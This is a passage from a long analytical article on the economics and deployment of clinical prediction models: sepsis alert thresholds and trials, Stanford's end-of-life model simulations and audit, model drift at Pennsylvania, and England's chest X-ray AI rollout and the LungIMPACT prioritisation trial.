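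Whether an additional case is worth 19 evaluations depends on the cost of missing it. Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, tried to set thresholds in this way. They used Medicare's payments for patients at UC San Diego Health. They matched 670 patients who had severe sepsis on top of another main diagnosis with similar patients who didn't have it. Medicare paid about $24,000 more on average for those with sepsis, though the median difference was only about $8,000. For each of 16 groups of diagnoses, a computer then chose the sensitivity that minimised the following sum:

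**(missed cases × cost of a missed case) + (false alarms × cost of a missed case ÷ α)**

Here α is the number of false alarms that together count as much as one missed case. Rogers and colleagues tried values from 17 to 27. In the Mass General Brigham example, each additional case caught comes with about 18 false alarms, so the lower threshold is worth using if α is 20 but not if it is 17. Rogers and colleagues admit that the right value is hard to determine.

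Nurses' pay has little influence on this choice. If a missed case costs $24,000 and α is 20, a false alarm costs $1,200, while 15 minutes of a nurse's time costs $15. The other $1,185 has to come from the harm and expense of treating people who don't have sepsis, including side effects and antibiotic resistance.

Rogers and colleagues estimated that a model with 90% accuracy could save Medicare $3.9 billion a year if every department used a sensitivity of 80%, and up to $4.6 billion if each group of diagnoses had its own threshold. They also estimated that a somewhat less accurate model could save $3 billion if doctors followed half of its alerts and $4 billion if they followed all of them, so better compliance was worth at least as much as better thresholds.

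These totals are too optimistic. Rogers and colleagues put the entire extra cost of sepsis in these patients at $5.2 billion, so a saving of $4.6 billion would remove 88% of it. That could happen only if sepsis added almost nothing to the bill once an alert had detected it, but many patients need intensive care however early treatment begins. The simulation also leaves out the cost of the software and has no separate item for the staff who respond. Three of the authors hold shares in a company developing such products.

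### What alerts do to deaths and costs

Randomised trials show fairly clearly that sepsis alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two. In one, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with an alert that also notified a pharmacist. The alert cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients in the alert group spent 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

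The largest trial with a result on deaths, SCREEN, used a simple rule instead of machine learning, sending an alert when a patient met two of three criteria (NEJM Journal Watch). It covered about 60,000 adults on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, which switched on the alerts at different times in a random order. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024). Both a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge each alert, so the benefit may have come as much from their response as from the rule. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* also mentions possible harms that would add downstream costs, namely overuse of antibiotics, more dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment.

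Most of the evidence on how AI systems affect deaths comes from studies without randomisation. At UC San Diego, mortality among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospital introduced a system called COMPOSER (*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*). Nurses received the alerts and passed about 55% of them on to doctors. In a study of another system, TREWS, at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't (*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*). But clinicians chose which alerts to act on promptly, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways that affected their survival.

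Another weakness of before-and-after studies is that hospital care improves for many reasons at once. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 patients in English NHS trusts. The odds of dying fell by 5% to 12% after the trusts introduced sepsis screening or, in one case, only electronic records. Once the researchers allowed for trends that had started earlier, the fall was significant in two of the three trusts that had introduced screening. The only study to link the Epic model itself to fewer deaths found 44% lower odds of dying after the model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues distrust that result because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

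Evidence on costs is thinner. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (2026) compares patients at one hospital before and after it introduced BIAlert-Sepsis in 2019. The average cost of an admission for sepsis fell from €26,517 to €24,630, and fewer patients needed intensive care. The hospital with 20,000 stays would have about 1,300 sepsis cases a year at Michigan's rate. If it saved nearly €1,900 on each, it would save roughly €2.5 million a year, several times the cost of having a dedicated nurse respond to alerts on every shift.

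The alerts probably did not cause all of that saving. The comparison period began in 2011, and much else in the hospital may have changed since. At Michigan, the original Epic model could have sped up treatment for only 7% of patients with sepsis. If BIAlert-Sepsis helped the same share, the hospital would have had to save about €26,000 on each of those patients, almost the whole cost of an average admission. Either it helped a much larger share, or something else reduced the costs.

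None of these studies appears to have counted the response team's pay. The evaluation of BIAlert-Sepsis lists implementation and maintenance as costs, but its abstract doesn't mention the staff who answered the alerts. Sendak and colleagues reported no economic results for Sepsis Watch. Royer writes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care at Duke had improved because of the app or because the nurses' calls kept reminding doctors about sepsis. If the calls were responsible, a study that counts only the cost of the software omits the cost of the nursing work that improved care.

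## Models that prompt end-of-life conversations: audits, staff capacity and decline

A nurse can respond to a sepsis alert with a phone call, but some predictions take days to act on. Advance care planning, for example, involves one or more conversations in which a seriously ill patient tells doctors and family what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Doctors often start it too late or not at all. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, cite a survey in which 70% of Californians said they would prefer to die at home. Only 30% of deaths happened at home in 2009.

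Stanford Health Care in California and the University of Pennsylvania Health System use machine learning models to estimate patients' risk of dying (within 12 months at Stanford) and prompt doctors to have end-of-life conversations with those at high risk. A prompt helps doctors who would otherwise forget, but does little when they have no time to talk. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* (Arioz, Allsop and colleagues, 2025) lists lack of time and unclear responsibilities among the barriers to these conversations.

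### The value of one conversation

While Stanford was planning how to use such a model, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) estimated how much of its benefit would remain on a busy general medical ward (*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*). A palliative care nurse read the charts of newly admitted patients without seeing the model's scores and answered a standard question about each: would you be surprised if this patient died in the next 12 months? The nurse answered no for 52 of the 178 patients in the analysis, and Jung and colleagues counted those 52 as the right patients for an end-of-life conversation.

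They then estimated what each kind of patient would cost the health system in the six months after leaving hospital, including the cost of the conversation.

| | Conversation held | No conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Right patient | $28,613 | $37,085 |
| Other patient | $14,970 | $11,646 |

A conversation with the right patient therefore saves $8,472, and an unnecessary one costs $3,324. Compared with holding no conversations at all:

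**net benefit = (right patients seen × $8,472) − (other patients seen × $3,324)**

The two terms cancel out when 28% of the conversations are with the right patients. On this ward, 29% of patients were the right ones, so talking to everybody would save only about $120 per patient, and nearly all the benefit comes from choosing patients well. With the model's best threshold and no limit on staff time, the estimated saving is almost $1,400 per admission, or about $4.7 million a year at the ward's average of 9.4 admissions a day.

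The $8,472 saving is the least reliable figure in this calculation. It is an inflation-adjusted result from a randomised trial of specialist palliative care teams in 2002 and 2003, and general doctors following a prompt may not save as much. Most of the saving also goes to insurers and other payers, while the hospital provides the staff. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that spending is a poor measure of the real aim, care that fits the patient's wishes. By that measure, a good conversation would count as a loss if the patient then asked for every possible treatment.

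### When staff run out of time

Jung and colleagues simulated 5,000 days on the ward, drawing each day's admissions at random from the 178 patients. They first assumed every correctly flagged patient had the conversation and then added the limits staff would face.

| Limit in the simulation | Share of the best-case benefit kept |
|---|---|
| One conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| 30% of patients refuse | Just under 75% |
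| Conversations take two days on average to complete | About 75% |
| Conversations take four days on average | 62.5% |
| Three a day, 10% refuse, two days on average | 65% |
| The same, with half of the missed patients reached after discharge | 76% |
| The same, with all of the missed patients reached after discharge | 90.5% |

Discharge matters so much because 57% of hospital stays lasted three days or less, and finding a time when the family can come can take that long. Adding staff on the ward had diminishing returns, since four or more patients rarely needed a conversation on the same day. At every starting level of staffing, an outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients added more value than one more ward conversation a day. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and a co-author of the study, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred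 AI, that without it the hospital might simply have added ward capacity.

The true loss is probably larger than the table shows. The simulation limited only how many correctly flagged patients staff could see, so wrongly flagged patients never took up a slot. On a real ward they would, because staff can't tell in advance which flags are wrong.

An invented example includes this effect. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in a year, 60 of them correctly, but staff have only 40 appointments. Suppose also that each correctly flagged patient who is seen saves $8,500 and each of the others costs $3,300.

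| | Right patients seen | Others seen | Net benefit | Share of full benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 appointments | 60 | 40 | $378,000 | 100% |
| 40 appointments, patients chosen at random | 24 | 16 | $151,200 | 40% |
| 40 appointments, highest risk first | 32 | 8 | $245,600 | 65% |
| The same, but 10 patients go home first | 24 | 6 | $184,200 | 49% |

The third row assumes that 80% of the 40 patients with the highest scores are the right patients to see. Seeing them first recovers a good part of the benefit lost to the shortage of appointments, so a hospital with few appointments should show staff a ranked list instead of a simple flag. The fourth row assumes that nobody fills the empty slots.

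These benefits don't yet subtract the cost of the software. If a year's share of the implementation cost plus the annual operating cost came to $200,000, the model would be worth having in the first and third rows and would lose money in the other two, even though its accuracy is the same in all four. The 60 patients left over in the third row include 28 whom the model flagged correctly. Seeing all 60 would add $132,400, or about $2,200 per appointment, compared with about $6,100 for each of the first 40.

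### Clinic days and the choice of model

If staff time limits a model's value, it might also change which model a hospital should choose. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, tested this with 19,331 surgical admissions at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). About 5% led to an unplanned readmission through the emergency department within 30 days. In the simulation, a clinician sees up to eight patients on each clinic day, starting with those at highest risk, and prevents 10% of the readmissions those patients would otherwise have had.

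The study compared four models. Two were UCLA's own, one that used laboratory results and one that didn't. The others, LACE and HOSPITAL, are established risk scores that need the length of the hospital stay, so staff can calculate them only on the day of discharge. Ranking accuracy is the same measure used in the sepsis studies, and 50% is no better than chance. The dollar figures are net savings over 847 days, after subtracting the clinician's pay.

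| Model | Ranking accuracy | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, with laboratory results | 85% | $302,000 | $469,000 | $524,000 |
| UCLA, without them | 73% | $151,000 | $234,000 | $273,000 |
| LACE | 74% | $59,000 | $113,000 | $208,000 |
| HOSPITAL | 72% | $53,000 | $106,000 | $181,000 |

The models ranked in the same order under every clinic schedule. The best model saved five times as much as LACE with a clinic on Mondays only, but two and a half times as much with a clinic every weekday, because a clinician who sees more patients will reach many of the right ones even with a weaker model. The difference in dollars was larger with five clinic days than with one, so even a hospital with plenty of staff would have reason to pay for the better model.

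LACE ranks patients slightly more accurately than UCLA's model without laboratory results, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would favor it. But LACE saves much less, because a Monday clinic that uses it can choose only among patients going home that day. UCLA's models give a score from the end of surgery, so the clinician can pick high-risk patients on any day of their stay.

The best schedule depends on what share of readmissions the clinician prevents. At 10%, moving from two clinic days a week to five adds about $309,000 in pay and only $55,000 in net savings with the best model. At 5%, the published costs imply that five days would save about $35,000 and two days about $162,000. LACE and HOSPITAL would lose money under every schedule. UCLA had no such clinic when Mišić and colleagues wrote, so the prevention rate is an assumption, although they cite a review of other programmes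 that found an average reduction of 18%. They left out the cost of acquiring the data and setting up the model.

### Stanford's audit of two models

These simulations assume that a hospital knows how accurate its models are on its own patients. Lu and colleagues set out to measure this at Stanford for two models that predict death within a year. One was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, and the other was Stanford's own, which doctors in hospital medicine were already using. The audit covered primary care, hospital medicine and the cancer wards, and examined overall accuracy and differences between groups of patients.

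Waiting a year to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a set period, which was two years in primary care. The palliative care nurse had already answered the same question. Many of the doctors received chocolates as thanks.

| Setting and model | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
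|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 9% | 37% | 83% |
| Cancer wards, Epic | 21% | 27% | 88% |
| Cancer wards, Stanford | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 11% | 20% | 76% |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 38% | 69% | 80% |

Stanford's model found far more of the right patients than Epic's. But on the cancer wards, doctors would not have been surprised by the death of 69% of the patients in its test, so flagging three-quarters of them did little to narrow the choice. A team with time for only one patient in five might do as well with Epic's shorter list, or with a higher threshold on Stanford's model. Some of the apparent advantage of Stanford's model may also exist because doctors could see its flags when they answered whether a patient's death would surprise them. One of the two cancer doctors said he sometimes looked at the flags for patients with rarer cancers.

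The most worrying finding was for Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other". On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged only two of the 22 such patients whom doctors thought might die within a year, and none of the 13 men among them. These numbers are small, and the doctors could have overestimated the risk. But a hospital that relied on the model's overall figures would have had no reason to check its results for this group.

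The audit took 8 to 10 months and 344 hours of staff time, or about $34,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Primary care took 145 hours, hospital medicine 111 and the cancer wards 88. Lu and colleagues give the staff time as 115 hours, which is the average per setting, and Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* repeats that number as the total for the whole audit. Doctors' answers accounted for only a small part of the 344 hours. Data processing and analysis took an average of 48 hours per setting, while requesting the answers and arranging the chocolates each took about 24 hours in the settings where the team did them.

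Lu and colleagues think repeating the audit would take about 75 hours per setting, because they could reuse their code and presentations, and that an established process could fit into a few weeks. Their audit took months because of competing priorities, the need to build relationships with colleagues and waits for replies. If a hospital holds back a useful model until the audit is finished, that delay could matter more than the hours of work.

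### Reviews before launch

Stanford later required a broader review of every AI system proposed for use there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which is named for fair, useful and reliable AI models. In the first stage, staff judge whether the system is worth having by defining the decision it should change, simulating how useful it would be with the available staff, projecting its finances and looking for ethical problems. In the second stage they plan how to install it, and in the third they plan how to monitor it and measure its effects. For the ethical part, the team interviews 8 to 10 people about each tool, including developers, users and patients (HEAL-AI's *Our Process*).

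By early 2024 six proposals had been through the first stage.

| Proposal | Patients a year | Financial projection | Moved towards launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find artery disease in the legs | 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Improve documentation and billing codes | 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Measure calcium in heart arteries on CT scans | 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
| Prevent emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | Needs outside money | No |
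| Detect a type of heart attack in the emergency department | 150 | Needs outside money | No |
| Detect sepsis that begins in hospital | 2,700 | Needs outside money | No |

The outcome in several of these cases depended on staffing and patient numbers. The proposal for cancer patients included full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group, and Callahan and colleagues say that adding other types of cancer could change the result. The heart attack model would have helped too few people to justify its cost. Both systems that moved ahead paid for themselves, though approval doesn't require this. One of them improves billing codes, and the reviewers warned that it could raise patients' own bills.

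Callahan and colleagues give no cost per assessment, but they report that the team could complete one stage of one assessment a month and hoped to launch three to five systems a year. Each launched system needs three stages, so four launches would fill the year and leave no time to review proposals that fail. The budget should also include the cost of reviewing failed proposals, since those reviews are part of finding the ones worth launching. However, stopping a bad project early could save the cost of integrating a model, which Callahan and colleagues, citing the Duke kidney paper, put at more than $200,000.

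### The decline at Pennsylvania

A model that passes review can still get worse in use. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm estimates cancer patients' risk of death and prompts their oncologists to ask about treatment and end-of-life preferences. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to a 2022 study led by the oncologist Ravi Parikh. Staff found the decline during a routine technical check. Parikh told KFF Health News, in an article published in Scientific American, that the tool had failed to prompt hundreds of conversations that patients needed, and that some of those conversations might have spared patients unnecessary chemotherapy.

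The pandemic could have weakened the model in several ways. For example, patients who stayed away from clinics would have had fewer recent test results for it to use. Gradual changes in medical practice can also weaken a model, and a single before-and-after comparison can't separate the two causes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a 2025 study of a model used for US veterans, dealt with this by measuring the change in performance from 2016 to 2018 separately from the change between 2019 and 2020.

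Without the check, the decline could have continued for a long time. Doctors notice false alarms because they waste time, but when the model misses a patient, the oncologist sees an ordinary list with fewer names and has slightly less work to do. The hospital would have kept paying to run the model while getting less from it, and any earlier study showing that the model worked would have become steadily less relevant. Parikh believes that the pandemic weakened other medical algorithms too, and says many institutions don't routinely monitor theirs.

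Lu and colleagues expect a repeat audit to take 75 hours, which would cost $7,500 at $100 an hour. That is less than the $8,472 value that Jung and colleagues assign to one conversation with the right patient. Their estimate comes from hospital inpatients and may not hold for Pennsylvania's cancer patients, but with hundreds of missed prompts, the audit would be worthwhile even if the estimate were far too high.

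## Chest X-ray AI in English hospitals: a late rollout and a trial that found no faster diagnosis

Duke and Stanford each fitted models into their own hospitals, while England tried to do this in 66 NHS trusts at once. Trusts are public organisations that each run one or more hospitals, and these 66 were just over half of the 124 that provide acute hospital care in England. The money came from the AI Diagnostic Fund, which NHS England, the body that runs the country's health service, announced in June 2023. The fund provided £21 million, an average of about £318,000 per trust, for software that looks for lung cancer and other diseases on chest scans.

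A chest X-ray is often the first test for lung cancer. English hospitals take more than 7 million a year, about 2.2 million of them at the request of a general practitioner (GP). A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer writes a report, and if something looks suspicious, the patient has a CT scan. The software marks possible abnormalities on the X-ray and can move it up the queue of images waiting for a report. Staff in the English programme had to finish their own reading before they looked at the software's, so the software was unlikely to speed up that reading. Any benefit had to come from staff reading urgent images first or from the software marking abnormalities they had missed.

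### A timetable that allowed one month

Two papers describe how the trusts bought the software and prepared to use it: *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) and *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). Both draw on the same 51 interviews, 57 observations of meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents. The research covered ten of the regional imaging networks through which the trusts bought the software, and looked more closely at six trusts in three of them. One network did not take part because it was having too much trouble with the project, so the results may understate the difficulties.

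| | Contract signed | Software in use with patients |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England's plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| Network A | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Network B | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Network C | September 2024 | January 2025 |

The three networks signed their contracts four to ten months late. The plan then allowed about a month to connect the software, get approvals and train staff, but these steps took the networks two to nine months. Across the programme, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the software by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), about a podcast made with the consultancy KPMG, reports that 64 trusts were using it by July 2026, with AI supporting one in three chest X-rays in England.

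A delay costs money because staff keep working on the project. Suppose each trust had the equivalent of one full-time employee on it, at £60,000 a year. Six extra months would cost £30,000 per trust and about £2 million across all 66, or nearly a tenth of the fund. Nobody has published the actual staff hours.

### Where the months went

Each network ran its own competition between suppliers. The companies had already been checked under a national framework for compliance with the rules on medical devices, data protection and computer security, but each network still had to write a specification, recruit a panel and score the tenders. Each received between four and nine tenders, for a total of about 66. If eight people spent two hours on every tender, the ten networks spent more than 1,000 hours on reading alone. Sixteen companies competed. Six networks chose one company, three chose another,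 and one had not finished.

A single national competition would have saved most of that work, but the networks wanted different things. Some had long queues of unread X-rays and cared most about finding the urgent ones, while others had had accidents with misplaced feeding tubes and wanted software that could spot them. Nearly all of the networks ended up with the same two suppliers, so a national shortlist of three or four suppliers would probably have met most of these needs.

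Price counted for between 20% and 50% of the score that panels gave each tender, and in most networks the winner came first for quality but did less well on price. But some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the tenders apart, and others had too many technical documents to get through. In their plans for connecting their software, suppliers often ignored the local systems the networks had described, so panels could not rely on those plans to estimate the cost of integration. Panel members thought that a demonstration on their own systems would have helped.

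Every network then had to answer queries from the losing companies, including allegations of bias, and there were also legal challenges. Several network staff had never dealt with anything like this. Once a decision stood, the networks discovered that they had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Some appointed a lead trust whose contract the other trusts agreed to adopt, while in other networks each trust did its own contracting. According to Ramsay and colleagues, this delayed preparations by several weeks.

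Most of the remaining work took place in individual trusts. Each trust had its own patient safety and data protection committees and its own forms, and many trusts would not or could not accept a form that another trust had completed. Some committees met so rarely that finished applications had to wait for the next meeting. In one case, a trust's clinical safety officer sped up the approval by spending a few hours in an extended project meeting going through the risk documents.

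Integration also had to start again at nearly every trust. A radiology department uses one system to manage requests and reports and another to store images, and the trusts had bought these from different companies. One network had already moved all its trusts onto the same systems, so it could set up the queue for urgent scans once. Another used the programme to adopt a shared image store, which delayed the AI but may make the next product easier to install. Duke's team had described the same difficulty with integrating its kidney model.

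Staff also had to test the software on old images. Some trusts then ran it in the background without letting it affect patients. In eight networks the supplier trained a few "super users", who were to train their colleagues. One trust could not limit access to trained staff because its imaging system did not control access person by person, so it kept a written log. That was manageable in radiology, but staff thought it would be much harder in an emergency department, where many more people look at X-rays and the staff change often. Some trained staff still did not feel confident and wanted to practise on real cases.

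Interviewees thought that having a project manager made a large difference. Trusts without one gave the work to radiologists, IT specialists or data managers on top of their usual duties, and much of it fell in the winter, when hospitals are busiest. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview published by the health policy think tank, one of the evaluators explained that these staff members' inexperience delayed the launch in some places. The extra work and delays may therefore have cost a trust more than a project manager's salary.

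Interviews and observations are good for finding causes like these, which no hospital database records, but much worse for measuring their effects. Apart from the several weeks lost to contracting, it is unclear how much delay each cause added, so a trust cannot use the research to decide whether to spend its next £50,000 on a project manager or on better IT.

### Adding up the costs afterwards

Ramsay and colleagues also set out what an economic evaluation of the programme would need to include. They list the costs of the AI tool itself, staff time, other resources and operating the software, and they name integration and monitoring among the costs that held trusts back. The evaluation would need to compare these costs with the time from X-ray to report, the number of CT scans that follow, the number of cancers found and how advanced they were.

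Much of this information was hard to get. NHS England required every trust to supply figures from before the launch, and released the money only when it had them. Seven networks had trouble producing the figures because staff had to extract them from several systems and combine them by hand. Eight of the 11 networks then in the programme had submitted figures the evaluators could examine, and the cancer figures were especially incomplete. Finding out whether AI led to earlier diagnosis requires linking X-ray records to the national cancer register, which many trusts had no way to do. It was also difficult to record disagreements between the software and the human reader in routine use.

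Even complete figures would have made it hard to isolate the AI's effect. Some networks introduced standard codes for X-ray reports or reorganised their reporting at about the same time, and a national screening programme for lung cancer was expanding. Some of these changes were shortening queues before the AI went live. Trusts could also adjust how readily the software flagged an X-ray, to control demand for CT scans, so the product they were evaluating might change from month to month.

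The second phase of the evaluation studied the software in use. Three of the evaluators told the Nuffield Trust that, where they could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. Staff mostly liked the tools. Results varied a lot between trusts, with more patients going on to further tests in some and fewer in others. Results were better where CT scanners were not already overstretched. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

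Overall costs were lower after the AI arrived than in the period just before, but the gain in QALYs was negligible, so the economic case for the software rests almost entirely on the lower costs. The cost data had notable gaps because trusts compiled the figures afterwards. Kevin Herbert, the team's health economist, described the recorded implementation costs as quite modest for a radiology department. They may well be, but the hours most likely to be missing are those that radiologists or data managers fitted in around other work. The saving also comes from a before-and-after comparison, so some of it may be due to the other changes.

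### A trial of moving suspicious X-rays up the queue

A randomised trial avoids that problem, and England had one running at the same time. It grew out of an earlier trial at a single hospital, in which radiographers read each chest X-ray on the spot and sent patients with suspicious ones straight to CT. The median time to lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the trial included only 49 cancers. Reading every X-ray immediately takes a lot of staff. If software could pick out the ones that needed it, hospitals might get much of the benefit with far less work.

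Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs in the LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The trial ran at five trusts from July 2023 to December 2024. Eight were planned, but three dropped out, mainly for logistical reasons, according to *Health Economic Analysis Plan* (Clarke and Ndwandwe, 2025).

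qXR, a product from the Indian company Qure.ai, analysed every X-ray in the trial. On randomly chosen weekdays, it also sent an alert to the radiology department's worklist when an image looked abnormal, so that staff could report that image first. On the other days it sent no alerts, and staff saw the software's marks when they reached the X-ray in the usual order.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
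|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, counting only scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancers were not diagnosed at an earlier stage when prioritisation was on. The wait for a CT scan looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis because many patients had a scan weeks or months later for an unrelated reason. The researchers therefore also looked at scans within 14 days.

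Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but that is only about 1% of 46 days. Even if every later step had moved forward by the same amount, the time to diagnosis would have barely changed. The radiographer Nick Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London trust that led the study, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." He meant telling the patient, booking the CT scan, finding a clinic appointment and holding a specialists' meeting to discuss the case. National guidance says that a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 scans took place within 72 hours, and 172 on the same day, divided almost equally between the two groups.

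The trial is less conclusive about diagnosis than Woznitza and colleagues suggest. They designed it to detect an improvement of ten days, and 558 patients had lung cancer. The margin of error around the two-day difference runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or roughly eight days sooner to seven days later, so a gain of a few days is still possible. The result for CT scans within 14 days is more precise and makes an average gain of more than a day unlikely.

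Prioritisation may also have increased the number of early CT scans, which comparing waits among people who had one would not show. On days with prioritisation, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a CT scan within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) on other days. That is about 175 more early scans than expected at the lower rate. A difference this large would be unusual by chance, but the trial was not designed to measure it and randomised days instead of patients, which makes chance differences more likely. If the difference is real, prioritisation either brought some scans forward or led to scans that would not otherwise have happened. There were 269 lung cancers in the group with prioritisation and 289 in the other, so any additional scans would have added a downstream cost without revealing more cancer.

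Staff in both groups of the trial had the AI software, and the groups differed only in whether it could reorder the queue. The trial therefore did not test whether chest X-ray AI works. Woznitza and colleagues think a comparison with no AI would also have shown little difference, which is a reasonable guess that the trial cannot confirm. Clarke and Ndwandwe plan to compare the costs and effects of using AI at the time of the X-ray, using it at the time of the report, and not using it. They will need data from outside the trial for the option without AI, because AI was used for every patient in the trial.

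The finding still matters for the trusts in the national programme, because eight of the ten networks in the evaluation had chosen prioritisation as one of the software's functions. Woznitza and colleagues recommend leaving it out for X-rays requested by GPs, since it adds to the cost and complexity of installation. A trust that has already set it up would save little by switching it off, and may have other reasons to keep it. For instance, a collapsed lung can need treatment within hours, and the trial measured outcomes only for patients with suspected lung cancer. A trust that has yet to install the software could skip setting up prioritisation, and could spend the money on CT appointments instead.

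### When the software and the radiologist disagree

The trial also shows how much work an AI system can create when its findings differ from people's. The software's findings differed in some way from the radiology report on 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers at the trusts reviewed 26,505 of these. They left out the other 1,756 because reviews were capped at 1,000 for some of the less serious types of finding.

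| Reviewers' recommendation | X-rays | Lung cancers diagnosed later |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 21,511 | 57 |
| CT scan and specialist team for suspected lung cancer | 672 | 232 |
| CT scan for a small spot on the lung (a nodule) | 559 | 52 |
| Referral for another suspected cancer | 52 | 5 |
| Other hospital follow-up | 634 | 11 |
| Follow-up by the GP | 3,077 | 21 |

The reviewers therefore found something to act on in 4,994 X-rays, or 19% of those they looked at. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, but that includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

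At an assumed three minutes per image, the review took about 1,325 hours, or nearly three-quarters of a full-time job for a year. At an assumed £100 an hour, it cost about £132,500, which is £1.42 for every X-ray in the trial and £27 for each one that needed action. A review of this kind for all 2.2 million X-rays that English GPs request each year would take about 33,000 hours, the work of 18 full-time radiologists, and cost £3.3 million.

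In ordinary use, disagreements with the software could take far less staff time. Staff who report the X-rays told the researchers that they could dismiss most of its false alarms quickly. If each disagreement took ten seconds, all 28,261 would take less than 80 hours. The time needed depends mainly on whether a trust lets the person writing the report decide alone or asks for a second opinion, so the trust should settle that before estimating the software's demands on staff time.

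The value of the review is harder to judge, because the software did not catch a mistake in every one of the 4,994 cases. An X-ray counted as a disagreement if the software and the report differed on any finding. For example, a radiologist might have correctly reported a suspected tumour while the software also marked an enlarged heart. The reviewers would then have recommended a CT scan that the patient was already going to have. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the original report was definitely wrong, and they have not yet finished analysing them.

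A better clue to the possible value comes from the patients who turned out to have lung cancer.

| Radiology report | Software | Lung cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

In 53 cases the software flagged an X-ray that the radiology report called normal, and these patients waited 68 days longer for a diagnosis than patients whose X-rays were called abnormal by both the software and the report. If a second look had brought all 53 diagnoses forward, the review would have been good value. At £20,000 per QALY, £132,500 is worth 6.6 QALYs, or an eighth of a QALY for each of the 53 patients, which earlier treatment of lung cancer could plausibly achieve.

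But a second look would probably not have helped most of these patients. The software may have flagged something other than the cancer, and if there were only a few definite errors, most of the original reports were reasonable given what was visible. If the review helped five patients, each would have to gain 1.3 QALYs to justify its cost, excluding the cost of any extra CT scans.

Hospitals could instead act on the software's flag even when a radiologist sees nothing, but the added work would then be scanning rather than reading. Among the X-rays with a disagreement, reviewers confirmed only 1,306 of the nodules that the software had marked and rejected 5,783. Lung cancer later appeared in 150 (2.6%) of the rejected cases, more than four times the rate in the trial as a whole, so the software may have been picking up something real. Scanning all of these patients would still mean 39 CT scans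 for each cancer. The number of scans for each cancer that would not otherwise have been found promptly would be higher, because many of these X-rays showed other signs that led to a scan anyway. Woznitza and colleagues suggest combining the software's findings with the patient's risk of lung cancer, which might identify the few patients worth scanning.

A hospital that only wants to know how well the software performs can review a random sample of disagreements. Reviewing 1,000 would take 50 hours and cost £5,000 on the same assumptions, which is similar to what Lu and colleagues expected to spend on repeating one part of Stanford's audit. Each trust may have to do this for its own product. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports on a British comparison of several products, which often flagged different patients. Some found more tumours than radiologists did,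 but often with many more false alarms. The disagreement rate at a trust with another supplier could therefore be much higher or lower than 30%.

### From eight days to four

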